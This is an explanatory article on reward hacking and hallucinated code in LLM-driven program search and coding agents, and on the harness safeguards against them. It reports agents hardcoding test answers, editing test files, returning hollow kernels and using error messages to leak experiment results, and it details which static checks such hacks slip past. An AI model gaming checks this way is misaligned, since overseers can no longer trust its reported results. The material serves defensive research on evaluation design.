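# Guarding AI-written code against reward hacking and hallucination with randomized and hidden tests

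## What an evaluation harness does in a search for code

In automated code search, a language model writes many versions of a program, called candidates. A second program, the harness, builds and runs each candidate and returns a numerical score, the reward. The search keeps the candidates with the highest rewards and prompts the model to improve on them. Researchers use such searches to look for faster code, better scheduling rules and new mathematical objects.

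Nobody reads most of the candidate programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's search system, that last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many thousands of lines long. Until a person looks at the winner, whatever the harness accepts counts as working code. The harness can pass a candidate that does not do the task (a false accept) or fail one that does (a false reject).

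### The loop in evolutionary search

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) described FunSearch, an early and influential form of the loop. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points with no three in a line, in an n-dimensional grid with three values per coordinate. The user writes an evaluation function and a fixed skeleton program, and the model fills in one short function that gives every point a priority. The skeleton adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and the score is the size of the resulting set. FunSearch discards programs that exceed their time or memory limit or return something invalid, and stores the rest in a database. For the next prompt, it draws two programs from the database, favouring high scorers, and asks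 the model for a third.

The published results took on the order of a million samples and included a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The skeleton skips every point that breaks the rule, so even a nonsensical priority function yields a legal set, though a small one.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions to whole files of code in any programming language. Its main loop draws a parent program and a few others from a database, builds a prompt, gets an edit from the model, applies the edit, runs the evaluator, and stores the new program with its scores. Google now sells this as a cloud service. Each run can include up to 100,000 programs, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. Customers write the evaluator and run it on their own machines, so they are responsible for the quality of the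 scoring.

Running the loop has also become cheap. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, to place as many ones as possible in a grid without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. Their harness counts the ones and checks for violations. An 11-by-21 grid has 219,450 choices of three rows and three columns, which a computer can check quickly, and a single violation sets the grid's reward to −1. The search established the exact maximum for three grid sizes where it was previously unknown, at a cost of under $30 per grid size.

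### Oracles, tolerances and gates

The oracle is the rule that decides whether an output is correct. Bhan and colleagues could write theirs directly from the problem's definition. That isn't possible for most engineering code, so the oracle compares the candidate's output with that of a reference implementation, which is trusted code and often slow.

The typical case is a GPU kernel, a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, in parallel on a graphics processor. Large AI systems run the same few kernels repeatedly, so a small gain in speed is worth money. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up the matrix-multiplication kernels that Google uses to train its language models. A harness for kernels compiles the candidate, feeds it inputs, compares the results with the reference and times the run. Computers round as they calculate, so a correct kernel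 that adds a million numbers in a different order from the reference gets a slightly different total. The oracle therefore accepts any output within some tolerance of the reference. The tolerance must be loose enough to avoid false rejects but tight enough to catch kernels that skip part of the work.

A gate is a pass-or-fail check that a candidate must clear before it can receive any score. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends correctness as a hard gate and describes this as the main defence against gaming. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so that a program passing four tests out of five scores 0.8 and the search can rank it above one that fails them all. Without partial credit, a search that finds only failing programs has no scores to guide it towards a correct one. However, if partial credit is added to a speed score,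 a fast incorrect program can outrank a slow correct one.

The scoring rule of Bhan and colleagues avoids this problem. Each candidate returns two grids. The first scores one point for each 1 it contains, but only if it has no violations. The second may have violations, but it adds at most half a point, which is less than the first grid would gain from one more 1.

### Coding agents and reinforcement learning

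A coding agent runs a smaller loop of its own, in which the model edits files, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. Visible tests are those the model can read or rerun. Hidden tests check the same task, but the search process has no access to their contents. In *Scattering Amplitudes as Programs* (2026), which applies program search to particle physics, the agent edits, tests and repairs code in its own workspace, and its submissions are scored by a separate evaluator that stays unchanged for the whole run.

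Error messages are also part of the loop. In one set of experiments in *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the harness sent the error text from failed evaluations back to the model for debugging. In two runs, the model deliberately used these messages to get results from its own experiments. One of its programs simulated about 150 rules while loading and returned their rankings in error messages. Neither run extracted any hidden test data.

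Reinforcement learning uses the reward to update the model itself. In *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) alternate between a FunSearch-style search and rounds of training. They pair higher-scoring and lower-scoring programs that the model wrote for the same prompt, then adjust the model's weights to make outputs like the higher scorer more likely. A false accept therefore influences every later candidate, including those whose prompts never contained it.

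*Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes a model for machine-learning engineering, reports that rewards on difficult tasks stalled at a very low level during training. Some models, especially the smaller ones, had started reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. A typical hack was to shuffle the sample submission and submit it as a solution.

### A lookup table that beats every sort

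A harness for a sorting task might hold three fixed lists of 1,000 numbers, run the candidate on each, and compare the outputs with the correct sorted lists. If all three match, it rewards speed.

Any real sorting program has to read all 1,000 numbers, since a number it never read could belong anywhere in the output. If it works by comparing pairs of numbers, it needs at least about 8,500 comparisons on average. A lookup table needs to read only one number. If the three lists begin with 17, 4 and 88, the first number identifies the list, and the candidate returns a stored answer.

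The search need not hit on the whole trick at once. Suppose a real sort takes 100 microseconds and a stored answer takes 1 (the timings are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them). Every step towards the table then raises the reward:

| Candidate | Average time on the three fixed lists | Result on a fresh list beginning with 23 |
|---|---|---|
| A real sort | 100 µs | correct, in 100 µs |
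| A real sort plus one stored answer | 67 µs | correct, in 100 µs |
| A real sort plus two stored answers | 34 µs | correct, in 100 µs |
| A real sort plus three stored answers | 1 µs | correct, in 100 µs |
| Three stored answers and nothing else | 1 µs | wrong |

Testing on one fresh list is enough to catch the candidate that is only a table of stored answers. The candidate that stores three answers and sorts every other list will pass that test. It would still rank first if the harness timed candidates on the old lists, so the timing has to use fresh lists too.

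### Why selection finds the flaw

A search returns the highest-scoring of thousands of candidate programs, so it can find a weakness in the harness that a programmer trying to write a sort would never trigger. Suppose one candidate in ten thousand exploits a flaw and scores higher than the candidates that don't. A reviewer who reads a dozen candidates will almost certainly miss the exploit, but a search that tries tens of thousands will probably return it.

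Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, encountered this problem on a public benchmark. The task is to order 300 transactions, split into three workloads of 100, and the score is 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan), where makespan is the time the schedule takes to finish. The validity check confirmed that the scheduled transactions formed a proper ordering, but not that all 300 were included. The best program that scheduled every transaction had a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386. The highest-scoring program scheduled only one transaction from each workload, omitting the other 297, which gave it a makespan of 46 and a score of 21,277.

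Two of the forty runs with that search method found the trick. Studies in this field usually report one run, sometimes three. A single run would have had a one-in-twenty chance of finding the trick, but the flaw would still have existed if that run had missed it.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reran the stored programs with a check for missing transactions. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates scored at its level. The search uses high-scoring programs as parents for new candidates, so a successful exploit spreads. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) warn in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that one hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents until further search is pointless. The rerun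 by Oved, Pony and colleagues also wiped out a headline result, as the best evolutionary method's apparent advantage over plain independent sampling on this task fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

The same audit covered four other tasks. Two geometry tasks yielded no exploits because their evaluators validate the output themselves. A task about planning data transfers yielded exploits because its harness calculated the price of a plan from network data that the candidate had supplied. (The harness in *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of geometry problems, avoids that mistake by recomputing the score of every returned point set.) The model and search methods were the same for every task, and the exploits appeared where the harness left something unchecked. The model also matters. When the team swapped GPT-5 mini for Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning schedulers they examined placed every transaction.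 That result applies only to those runs, since the hole in the validity check remained.

Other searches have had the same problem. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports a search for rules that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. The search produced a program that discarded nothing, because the evaluator never compared the length of the output with the memory budget. A one-line check fixed this. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments and call reward hacking a frequent failure pattern. One participant found a program that had defined its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length".

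False rejects usually do less damage than false accepts in a search of this kind. Losing one good candidate among thousands matters little, but one high-scoring false accept can become the final answer. False rejects do serious damage when a check rejects a whole family of good solutions, such as every kernel that adds numbers in a different order from the reference, because the search then never reaches them, however long it runs.

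### The safeguards and their targets

A compilation gate rejects any candidate that does not build. It is meant to catch one kind of hallucinated code, which refers to things that do not exist, such as a sorting function that no library contains. Further checks on the source text reject candidates that contain forbidden operations, such as commands that inspect the running harness, before the code runs.

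Randomized tests draw their inputs at random, ideally after the candidate program is submitted, so that it can't pass by returning stored answers. Hidden tests are meant to catch code that works on the visible cases and little else, such as a sort that mishandles negative numbers because the visible lists contained only positive ones. A complete oracle rejects outputs that meet only part of the task's definition. If the oracle for the sorting task checked only that the output was in ascending order, a program could pass by returning an empty list, which is the same trick as in the transaction scheduler example.

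A round-trip check applies an operation and then its inverse, and compares the result with the original. For example, it catches a compressor that makes files tiny by discarding data. Isolation runs the candidate where it cannot reach the expected answers, the clock or the score, which prevents it from copying the answers or altering the measurement.

The last safeguard is review by a person or by a judge, a language model that reads a candidate's code or working record and decides whether the candidate is legitimate. Review is meant to catch false accepts that can't be detected from the outputs, such as the sorting function that checks three stored answers before it sorts, which returns the right result on nearly every list.

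## Telling reward hacking, hallucinated code and ordinary bugs apart

Suppose a candidate for the sorting task fails on lists with negative numbers. The model may have made a mistake, written only what the visible lists required, or deliberately left out the code for negative numbers to save time because those lists contained none. The program text could be identical in all three cases, so it is hard to tell whether the failure is an ordinary bug or reward hacking.

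### Reward hacking

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the usual informal definition of reward hacking, in which an agent discovers an effective but unintended way to obtain its reward. Sometimes the scoring rule is at fault, as in the scheduling task whose check never counted the transactions, and the rule has to be rewritten. In other cases the rule is reasonable but the program can get around it, as with the AlphaEvolve program that changed the meaning of "length", and the environment has to be patched. The boundary between these cases is fuzzy because the rule and the environment together define the task.

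Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replaced the word "unintended" with a comparison between two reward functions. The proxy is what the system optimizes, and the true reward measures what its designers want. The original definition concerns policies, which are rules for choosing actions, but it carries over to candidates. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are candidates A and B such that

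proxy(B) > proxy(A) and true(B) < true(A).

Moving from A to B then raises the score but makes the result worse. In the scheduling task, A is the best complete schedule, and B is the higher-scoring schedule that leaves out nearly all the transactions.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change of plan can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If it counts only the attic, it is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning just the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit things if their combined value is no greater than that of any single thing it includes. A test suite omits nearly every possible input, so it will rarely meet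 that standard.

If policies may act at random, every imperfect proxy is hackable unless the proxy or the true reward is constant. A search over programs of limited length, however, chooses from a finite set, and Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set has some imperfect proxies that can't be hacked. The proof gives no reason to think that any particular test suite is one of them.

Hackability is a property of the harness and the task, so a harness can be hackable even if a search never finds the pair of candidates that proves it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as an event that occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than some baseline policy. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. For example, the sorting program with three stored answers can be written to compare the whole list before using one, so that its output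 is always correct. If the baseline is whatever the model writes without a search, including some sorts that fail, this program beats the baseline and is not a hack under the *Correlated Proxies* definition. But a harness that times candidates on the three fixed lists would rank it above a real sort that is 10% faster on everything else, which is the reversal that Skalse and colleagues describe. This program counts as reward hacking in the ordinary sense, raising the score without doing the intended task, if the task was to sort new lists quickly.

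### Hallucinated code

"Hallucinated code" can mean code that refers to something that does not exist, such as a library, function or parameter. It can also mean code that runs and uses only real names, but does not perform the computation that its name or comments describe. For example, a function called "compress" might return its input unchanged. Code of this second kind can be called a hollow implementation.

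Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, separate hallucinations from errors by imagining a perfect debugger, who may correct the code but must keep the algorithms and libraries it relies on. Faults that this debugger can repair are errors, and the rest are hallucinations. A quicksort with a wrong boundary is an error, because the algorithm is real and correcting one line fixes it. An import of a module that doesn't exist is a hallucination, because the debugger would have to remove the import. This distinction works less well for hollow implementations, because a debugger who replaces a placeholder with a working body has written the program rather than repaired it.

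The same study gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that cannot be met, such as using a package that was never published or counting the distinct items in a stream with a fixed amount of memory. The models hallucinated code in 54% of their responses. Of these hallucinations, 47% would have failed because they installed, imported or called something that does not exist. Another 43% would have compiled and run but not done what they claimed to do. On 91 similar tasks that did have solutions, the hallucination rate was 5%.

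Other researchers define hallucinated code differently. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, count only code that gets a library wrong, and liken syntax errors to bad grammar. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) counts a bubble sort as a hallucination if the user asked for a merge sort. Hallucination rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definitions match.

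The two kinds of hallucination affect a search very differently. Code with an invented name usually crashes and scores nothing, so the search discards it. Hollow code usually runs faster than code that does the work. If the harness accepts it, the search will favor it, and the hallucination does the same damage as a deliberate hack.

### Bugs and overfitting

An ordinary bug is a mistake in code written to perform the specified computation. Overfitting means the code fits the visible tests better than it fits the specification, and it can happen without trickery.

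*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones. In one task, agents had to build a database. The visible tests checked each type of query separately, and the hidden tests combined them, as the specification required. One agent wrote a separate handler for each feature, with no way to pass information between them. It scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate hacking, but their measure counts it as reward hacking, along with a fake compiler that had memorized its tests. The gap is a good measure of overfitting, but it doesn't show the cause.

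### Two questions

Much of the disagreement comes from running two questions together. Does the code do the specified computation on every valid input? And was the departure from the task aimed at the score? The sorting task shows how the answers can vary:

| Candidate | Correct on every list? | Aimed at the score? |
|---|---|---|
| A sort with an off-by-one mistake | no | probably not |
| A call to a sorting function that does not exist | no | probably not |
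| A function named "sort" that returns the list unchanged | no | unclear |
| A sort that fails on negative numbers, which the visible lists lack | no | unclear |
| Three stored answers and nothing else | no | yes |
| A real sort that first compares the whole list with three stored ones | yes | yes |

A test harness runs a program and measures its output, so it can check only whether the program is correct on the inputs it tries. Two copies of the same program give the same outputs whatever led the model to write them, which means tests can't distinguish an unintentional mistake from reward hacking.

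In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) show that code can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones without being a reward hack. They gave coding agents programming-contest problems and held back some of the tests. In 14 cases, an agent's solution passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Manual review found that seven of these were hacks and three were heuristics, meaning partial methods that happen to work on many inputs. The other four were honest failures, three because the code was too slow and one because it missed an edge case.

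Evidence of what a model was trying to do has to come from other sources. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses written reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules of a game before breaking them. It also uses repetition, since a model that hacks once in a run almost always does so again. This is good evidence where it exists, but a model may not write down its reasons.

In an evolutionary search, a program may exploit the scoring without the model having intended it. A model could leave transactions out of a schedule by accident, and the search would keep the program because it scored well. For someone deciding whether to accept a candidate, an accidental bug that raises the score is as bad as a deliberate exploit, and a harness that tests correctness thoroughly will reject both.

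Ignoring aim still has drawbacks. A deliberate hack is a reason to distrust everything else from the same run and to look for the hole it exploited, while a bug is little evidence about the next program. In reinforcement learning, an honest failure and a failed cheat both earn zero, so the reward does not favor honesty. A harness that checks only correctness will also pass the last program in the table, because its fault shows up only in the timing.

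### A loop that always counts to 64

Deciding whether code is correct on every valid input can also be hard, because someone has to say which inputs are valid. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, Meta, July 2026) examined GPU kernels that language models wrote for KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. One task applies a chain of six operations to data that ends up in 64 channels, or parallel layers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel with a loop that always counts to 64, which lets the compiler lay out every step in advance and keep the intermediate values in the processor's fastest memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard library that supplies the reference implementation, but it would ignore any channels beyond the 64th without raising an error.

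Two language models acting as judges called a kernel that hardcoded the number of channels a hack. They had been instructed to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs, not just for the sizes in the test. Zhang and colleagues overruled them on manual review, because the task always has 64 channels and human engineers hardcode such numbers too.

The dispute was over whether the task includes inputs with 65 channels, not over what the code does. Zhang and colleagues treat the sizes as fixed and the values as free to vary, so a kernel that works only on positive numbers fails. This is a sensible convention, since a finished neural network keeps its sizes while the numbers passing through it change, but the task description should state it.

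They also accepted a kernel with a loop fixed at 128, the size used in the test, although the reference code for that task defaults to 512. This verdict is harder to defend, because anyone who built the model with its default settings would get wrong answers. A kernel that checks the size and rejects any it doesn't support would satisfy both the judges and the engineers, with almost no loss of speed.

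The review also involved guessing intent. One kernel read a list of labels by row instead of by column, and this was classed as a genuine hack, though it could just as easily be a bug.

### Three tasks whose answer is always zero

In three other KernelBench tasks, the correct output is zero whatever the input. One replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero. Another reduces each row to its largest number and then subtracts the row's average, which is now that same number. A third shifts groups of numbers so that each group averages zero, and then takes the overall average. GPT-5.5 returned zeros for all three, with reported speedups of 235, 34 and 71 times respectively.

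Zhang and colleagues blame the benchmark's specifications and exclude the three tasks. The verdict on the code seems right. It gives the specified output on every valid input, so no hidden test could fail it, and an engineer who really needed one of these computations could not ask for a better program. (The averaging task is a partial exception. In PyTorch, this kind of shift includes by default an adjustable offset that starts at zero. If training changed the offset, the answer would generally no longer be zero.)

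The fault lies in using these tasks to measure skill at writing kernels. KernelBench takes the geometric mean of the speedups, and a few enormous values can raise it noticeably. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.85 times PyTorch's speed on the other tasks in the same group. Adding these three back would raise that to about 0.98, making the model appear nearly as fast as PyTorch.

This problem is best caught in the reference implementation, before any search begins. Zhang and colleagues ran each reference with three random seeds under four different scalings of the input, and only these three tasks gave the same output every time. They kept three other tasks in which algebra allowed speedups of more than ten times, because the output still depended on the input. Both kinds of shortcut are mathematically valid, but a constant output leaves nothing for a kernel to compute.

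### When the tests contradict the specification

Sometimes a candidate cannot satisfy both the specification and the tests. In nine of the 154 problems that Gabor and colleagues used, the tests conflicted with the problem statement. Some tests accepted only one answer where the statement allowed several, and others included cases that broke the problem's own rules. Such tests can falsely reject a correct program and falsely accept one written to match them.

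Agents cheated far more often on these nine problems than on the other 145. OpenAI's Codex hardcoded test answers in four of the nine and one of the 145, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so in three of the nine and three of the 145. Nine problems are too few to give precise rates, but the difference is large.

Whether such a pass counts as hacking depends on the definition. Gabor and colleagues note that "fixing" a test file so that it accepts every correct answer could reasonably be considered benign, or even desirable. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts any edit to a test file as hacking, whatever the agent goes on to submit. Across the four main versions of that experiment, 193 runs counted as hacks, and in 70 of them the agent had edited a test file but submitted a correct solution. Judged by the code alone, more than a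 third of the hacks would disappear. The stricter rule makes sense for a search, because an agent that rewrites the tests it disagrees with has taken over the job of deciding what is correct. (ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that plants contradictions on purpose, likewise counts any pass as a hack.)

The task still needs to be fixed, and the agent can often report the defect. Gomez ran eight frontier models on nine defective problems, and they hacked in 23.6% of runs, compared with almost none when the checker was correct. Giving them a tool for reporting defects reduced this to 15.0%. Adding a written policy against editing tests and hardcoding answers reduced it to 5.3%, with no detectable change in how many problems they solved. The agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them identified the actual defect.

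## Compilation gates and other checks on the source

The easiest checks to apply to a candidate examine its source without running it. These static checks need no test inputs, and most take seconds. They are good at catching invented names but much weaker at catching hollow implementations, except for formal proofs, which take far more effort.

### From parsing to loading

Suppose a sorting candidate in C++ calls "fast_sort", a function that no library contains. The compiler stops the build when it looks up the name. If the model has also written a declaration for fast_sort (a line giving its name and types but no body), the compiler accepts the call. The linker, which joins the compiled pieces into one program, then fails because it can't find the body. Each stage of a build establishes something different, and Python postpones or omits most of them:

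| Stage | What a pass establishes | What it catches in C++ | What happens in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the language's grammar | Code that breaks off halfway or has English mixed in | The same, since Python parses a whole file before running it |
| Name and import resolution | Every name has a declaration | Invented functions and library files | An error only when the program reaches the line |
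| Type checking | Arguments and results fit the declarations | Invented parameters and methods | An error only when the program reaches the call |
| Linking | Every function the program uses has a body | Functions that the model declared but nobody wrote | No such stage for ordinary Python code |
| Loading | The machine has the shared libraries the program needs | Libraries missing from the test machine | An error when the program imports the library |

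A Python candidate that calls a nonexistent function, fast_sort, only for lists longer than 10,000 numbers will run without error in a harness whose lists have 1,000. Another candidate may import an invented library inside an error handler that falls back to ordinary code, so the failed import doesn't crash the program and the library contributes nothing.

For Python code, the harness can get some of a compiler's checks by running a separate type checker first. The checker can find an invented parameter only if the library supplies type information, and it may reject valid programs that create names at runtime.

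Some GPU code has the same gap. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels inside Python, compiles a kernel when the program first launches it, so it never compiles a kernel that the program doesn't launch.

### Invented packages

Import checks are also unreliable when they depend on a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, because anyone can add packages to it. If language models keep inventing the same package name, an attacker can register it and upload malicious code. The import then succeeds, and the candidate passes the gate. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Attackers can collect the names by sampling popular models at scale, and *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that a coding agent that installs such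 a package may run the attacker's code in its own environment.

In the standard measurement of package hallucination, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Across 576,000 code samples, an average of 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open ones pointed to packages that did not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 was at 4.8%. The open model had caught up with the commercial ones, which had barely improved. The models answered without looking anything up, and an agent that can search the package registry may do better.

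Hallucinated imports are easy to miscount. The line "import cv2" is correct Python, but the package is called opencv-python, so a check that searches PyPI for "cv2" tests the wrong name. Churilov's earlier versions counted some such correct imports as hallucinations and relied on old package lists. Fixing both problems, along with some smaller ones, lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth.

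The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers don't seem to be rushing to exploit this. Packages appeared under 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

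Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, follow the PyPI lookup with a classifier that scores each package on ten features of its name and registry record. Across 300 prompts, 76% of runs produced code with no invented packages. The hallucination rate was at most 10% on routine tasks and between 40% and 73% on prompts designed to elicit invented names.

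A simpler defence is for the operator of a search to install a fixed set of packages in advance, block downloads and reject any import outside the set. Registering a package then doesn't help an attacker, because nothing downloads it. However, this check also wrongly rejects any candidate that needs a real package the operator left out.

This matters even more if the search is used to train the model. Churilov recounts a warning from Spracklen and other collaborators about methods that use a registry to separate real names from invented ones. If an attacker registers an invented name in advance, the registry check labels it valid, and the training then treats it as correct.

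### Code that compiles and does no work

A compiler checks that the parts of a program fit together, but it has no description of the task to check them against. If a function is meant to sort a list of integers, a hollow implementation that returns the list unchanged, or returns an empty one, will still compile because its input and output types are correct.

In GPU work the problem goes further, because a candidate can compile, return the right answer and still not do the task. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5 by reinforcement learning to write Triton kernels that replace PyTorch operations. A candidate that fails to compile or gives a wrong output earns 0. A correct one earns

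reward = σ(speedup − 0.8), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Speedup is the running time of PyTorch's compiled version divided by that of the candidate.

The easiest way to get a decent reward is to write no kernel and call PyTorch instead. This gives the right output at close to the baseline speed, and at exactly that speed the reward is σ(0.2), or about 0.55. Before training, GPT-5 got 43.7% of the test problems right on the first attempt, with an average speedup of 0.73. At those rates, an honest attempt to write a kernel would earn roughly 0.2 on average. Without a further check, training would push the model towards the hack.

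Tehrani and colleagues found six versions of it. In most of them PyTorch does the real work and the custom kernel is there for show, so comparing outputs can't expose the trick. Their first defence is a static reachability analysis, which works in three steps:

1. It parses the candidate into a syntax tree and lists every function marked as a GPU kernel.
2. Starting from the class that the harness calls, it collects every name mentioned there. Where a name belongs to another function or class in the file, it collects the names in that definition too, and continues until it finds nothing new.
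3. It looks for the kernels among the collected names. If none of them appears, the reward is 0.

Applying this rule to the six hacks shows how far it reaches:

| Hack | What the candidate does | Result of the reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's operator and defines no kernel | Rejected |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel but never calls it | Rejected, unless it uses another kernel |
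| Unused output | Runs a kernel and discards the result | Accepted |
| Ghost optimization | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Accepted |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a kernel | Accepted |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zeros or multiply by ones | Accepted |

Tehrani and colleagues say the analysis enforces that the candidate contains a kernel "actually launched during evaluation", but the rule they give establishes only that the code mentions a kernel somewhere along the chain of definitions. In their example of a ghost optimization, the candidate uses PyTorch if a certain variable is empty and the custom kernel otherwise. The variable is always empty, so the candidate always uses PyTorch. The analysis collects names from both branches without determining which one will run. No static check can determine this for every program,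 though a harness could record which kernels the GPU launches.

The team sends candidates that pass this analysis to a judge, a second copy of GPT-5 with a list of known hacks. The reachability rule is still useful because it gives the same result every time for the same code, takes almost no compute and removes the crudest hack before more compute-intensive checks run.

The feedback from such a check needs some care. The evaluation tool that Tehrani and colleagues built returns the reason for a rejection, along with advice on how to avoid it. That helps a model that made an honest mistake. It also gives the search a description of the pattern it has to avoid, and an identity kernel is a small edit away from a baseline kernel. (The model had this tool only when it was solving problems after training, so the messages did not shape its weights.)

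### Following the data

A check that the code mentions the right function is easy to pass. A stricter static check traces whether the function's result reaches the output. Li, Petrovic and Park (2026) built one in *Bolo* for a different task. Bolo uses coding agents to repair or write the code needed to run trained models from the website Hugging Face, which hosts millions of them, many without working code. It first tests whether a program runs without an error, but an agent can pass this test with a program that ignores its input and prints a few meaningless lines.

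The second test, called HalluVer, turns the program into a graph of how values flow from one step to the next. The graph must contain three things:

1. a call to a known library function that loads the intended model;
2. a call that runs this model on the task's input, possibly after some preparation;
3. a path from the result of that call to the program's final output.

A program that loads the wrong model fails the first requirement, and a program that runs the right model but prints a fixed answer fails the third. HalluVer identifies the loading and computing calls from a list compiled by hand for each library.

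All the programs in the evaluation had already run without an error. HalluVer flagged 91 of 481 programs for models that the standard interface should have supported, and 119 of 1,316 for models outside it. A human expert then read every flagged program and an equal number of unflagged ones. The expert confirmed 67 hallucinated programs among the 481 and 71 among the 1,316, or 14% and 5%.

Li and colleagues report HalluVer's precision, the share of flagged programs that were flagged correctly, as 79.8% and 78.9%. These figures leave out 36 valid programs that HalluVer flagged although its list didn't cover them. Counting them lowers the precision to 74% and 60%. A search that excludes flagged programs would lose every valid program that uses an unlisted function. Bolo sends flagged programs to a person or a judge before excluding them.

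The reported recall, meaning the share of hallucinated programs that the test catches, is better, at 98.5% and 100%. The test is clearly useful, but how much it misses is less certain than these figures imply, because the expert read only a sample of the unflagged programs. One miss among the 91 sampled in the first group suggests about four among all 390, which would put the recall nearer 94%. In the second group, the expert found no misses among the 119 sampled, but there could still be as many as 30 among the 1,197 that HalluVer passed.

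A similar rule requiring a GPU kernel's result to reach the output would also reject the unused-output hack. It would still accept an identity kernel, because the answer passes through the kernel. HalluVer has the same limit. It allows any processing between the model's result and the final output, so a program could multiply the result by zero and pass. Data flow shows that one value can affect another, which isn't enough to show that the computation is correct.

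### Proof as a gate

A proof checker is the strongest static gate, because it can establish what a program does on every input. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For a sort, it might require the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the numbers in the input. The model then writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and the checker verifies each step of the proof.

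This arrangement suits language models well. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it doesn't matter if the model hallucinates nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject the proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can examine closely.

Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, applied this to the 100 single-operation tasks of KernelBench, the set of GPU problems that the always-zero tasks came from. Coding agents running Claude models wrote the kernels in Kuiper, a framework in which programs include their proofs. Kuiper's types rule out memory errors and data races (bugs in which parallel threads interfere with one another), as long as the code uses none of Kuiper's unsafe features. The agents first made each kernel pass the ordinary tests, since a failed test wastes much less work than a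 failed proof. Then they wrote a specification and a proof, and revised the proof and the code whenever verification failed.

They solved all 100 tasks. ProofWright, an earlier system that annotated CUDA kernels after a model had written them, proved memory safety and freedom from data races for 74% of these tasks, but proved that the kernel computed the right function for only 14%. The Kuiper kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned code on speed, which is a serious drawback if the purpose of the search is speed.

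Most of the specifications also don't account for rounding, so even a proved kernel needs a numerical test. For a minority of tasks (14 according to the main text, 22 according to the appendix), the proof guarantees the exact floating-point result. For the others, it guarantees that the formula is right in ideal arithmetic but sets no limit on the numerical error. On one task, a kernel that added about a million products from left to right met this standard but failed KernelBench's own test because rounding errors accumulated. A different summation method fixed the problem without a change to the specification.

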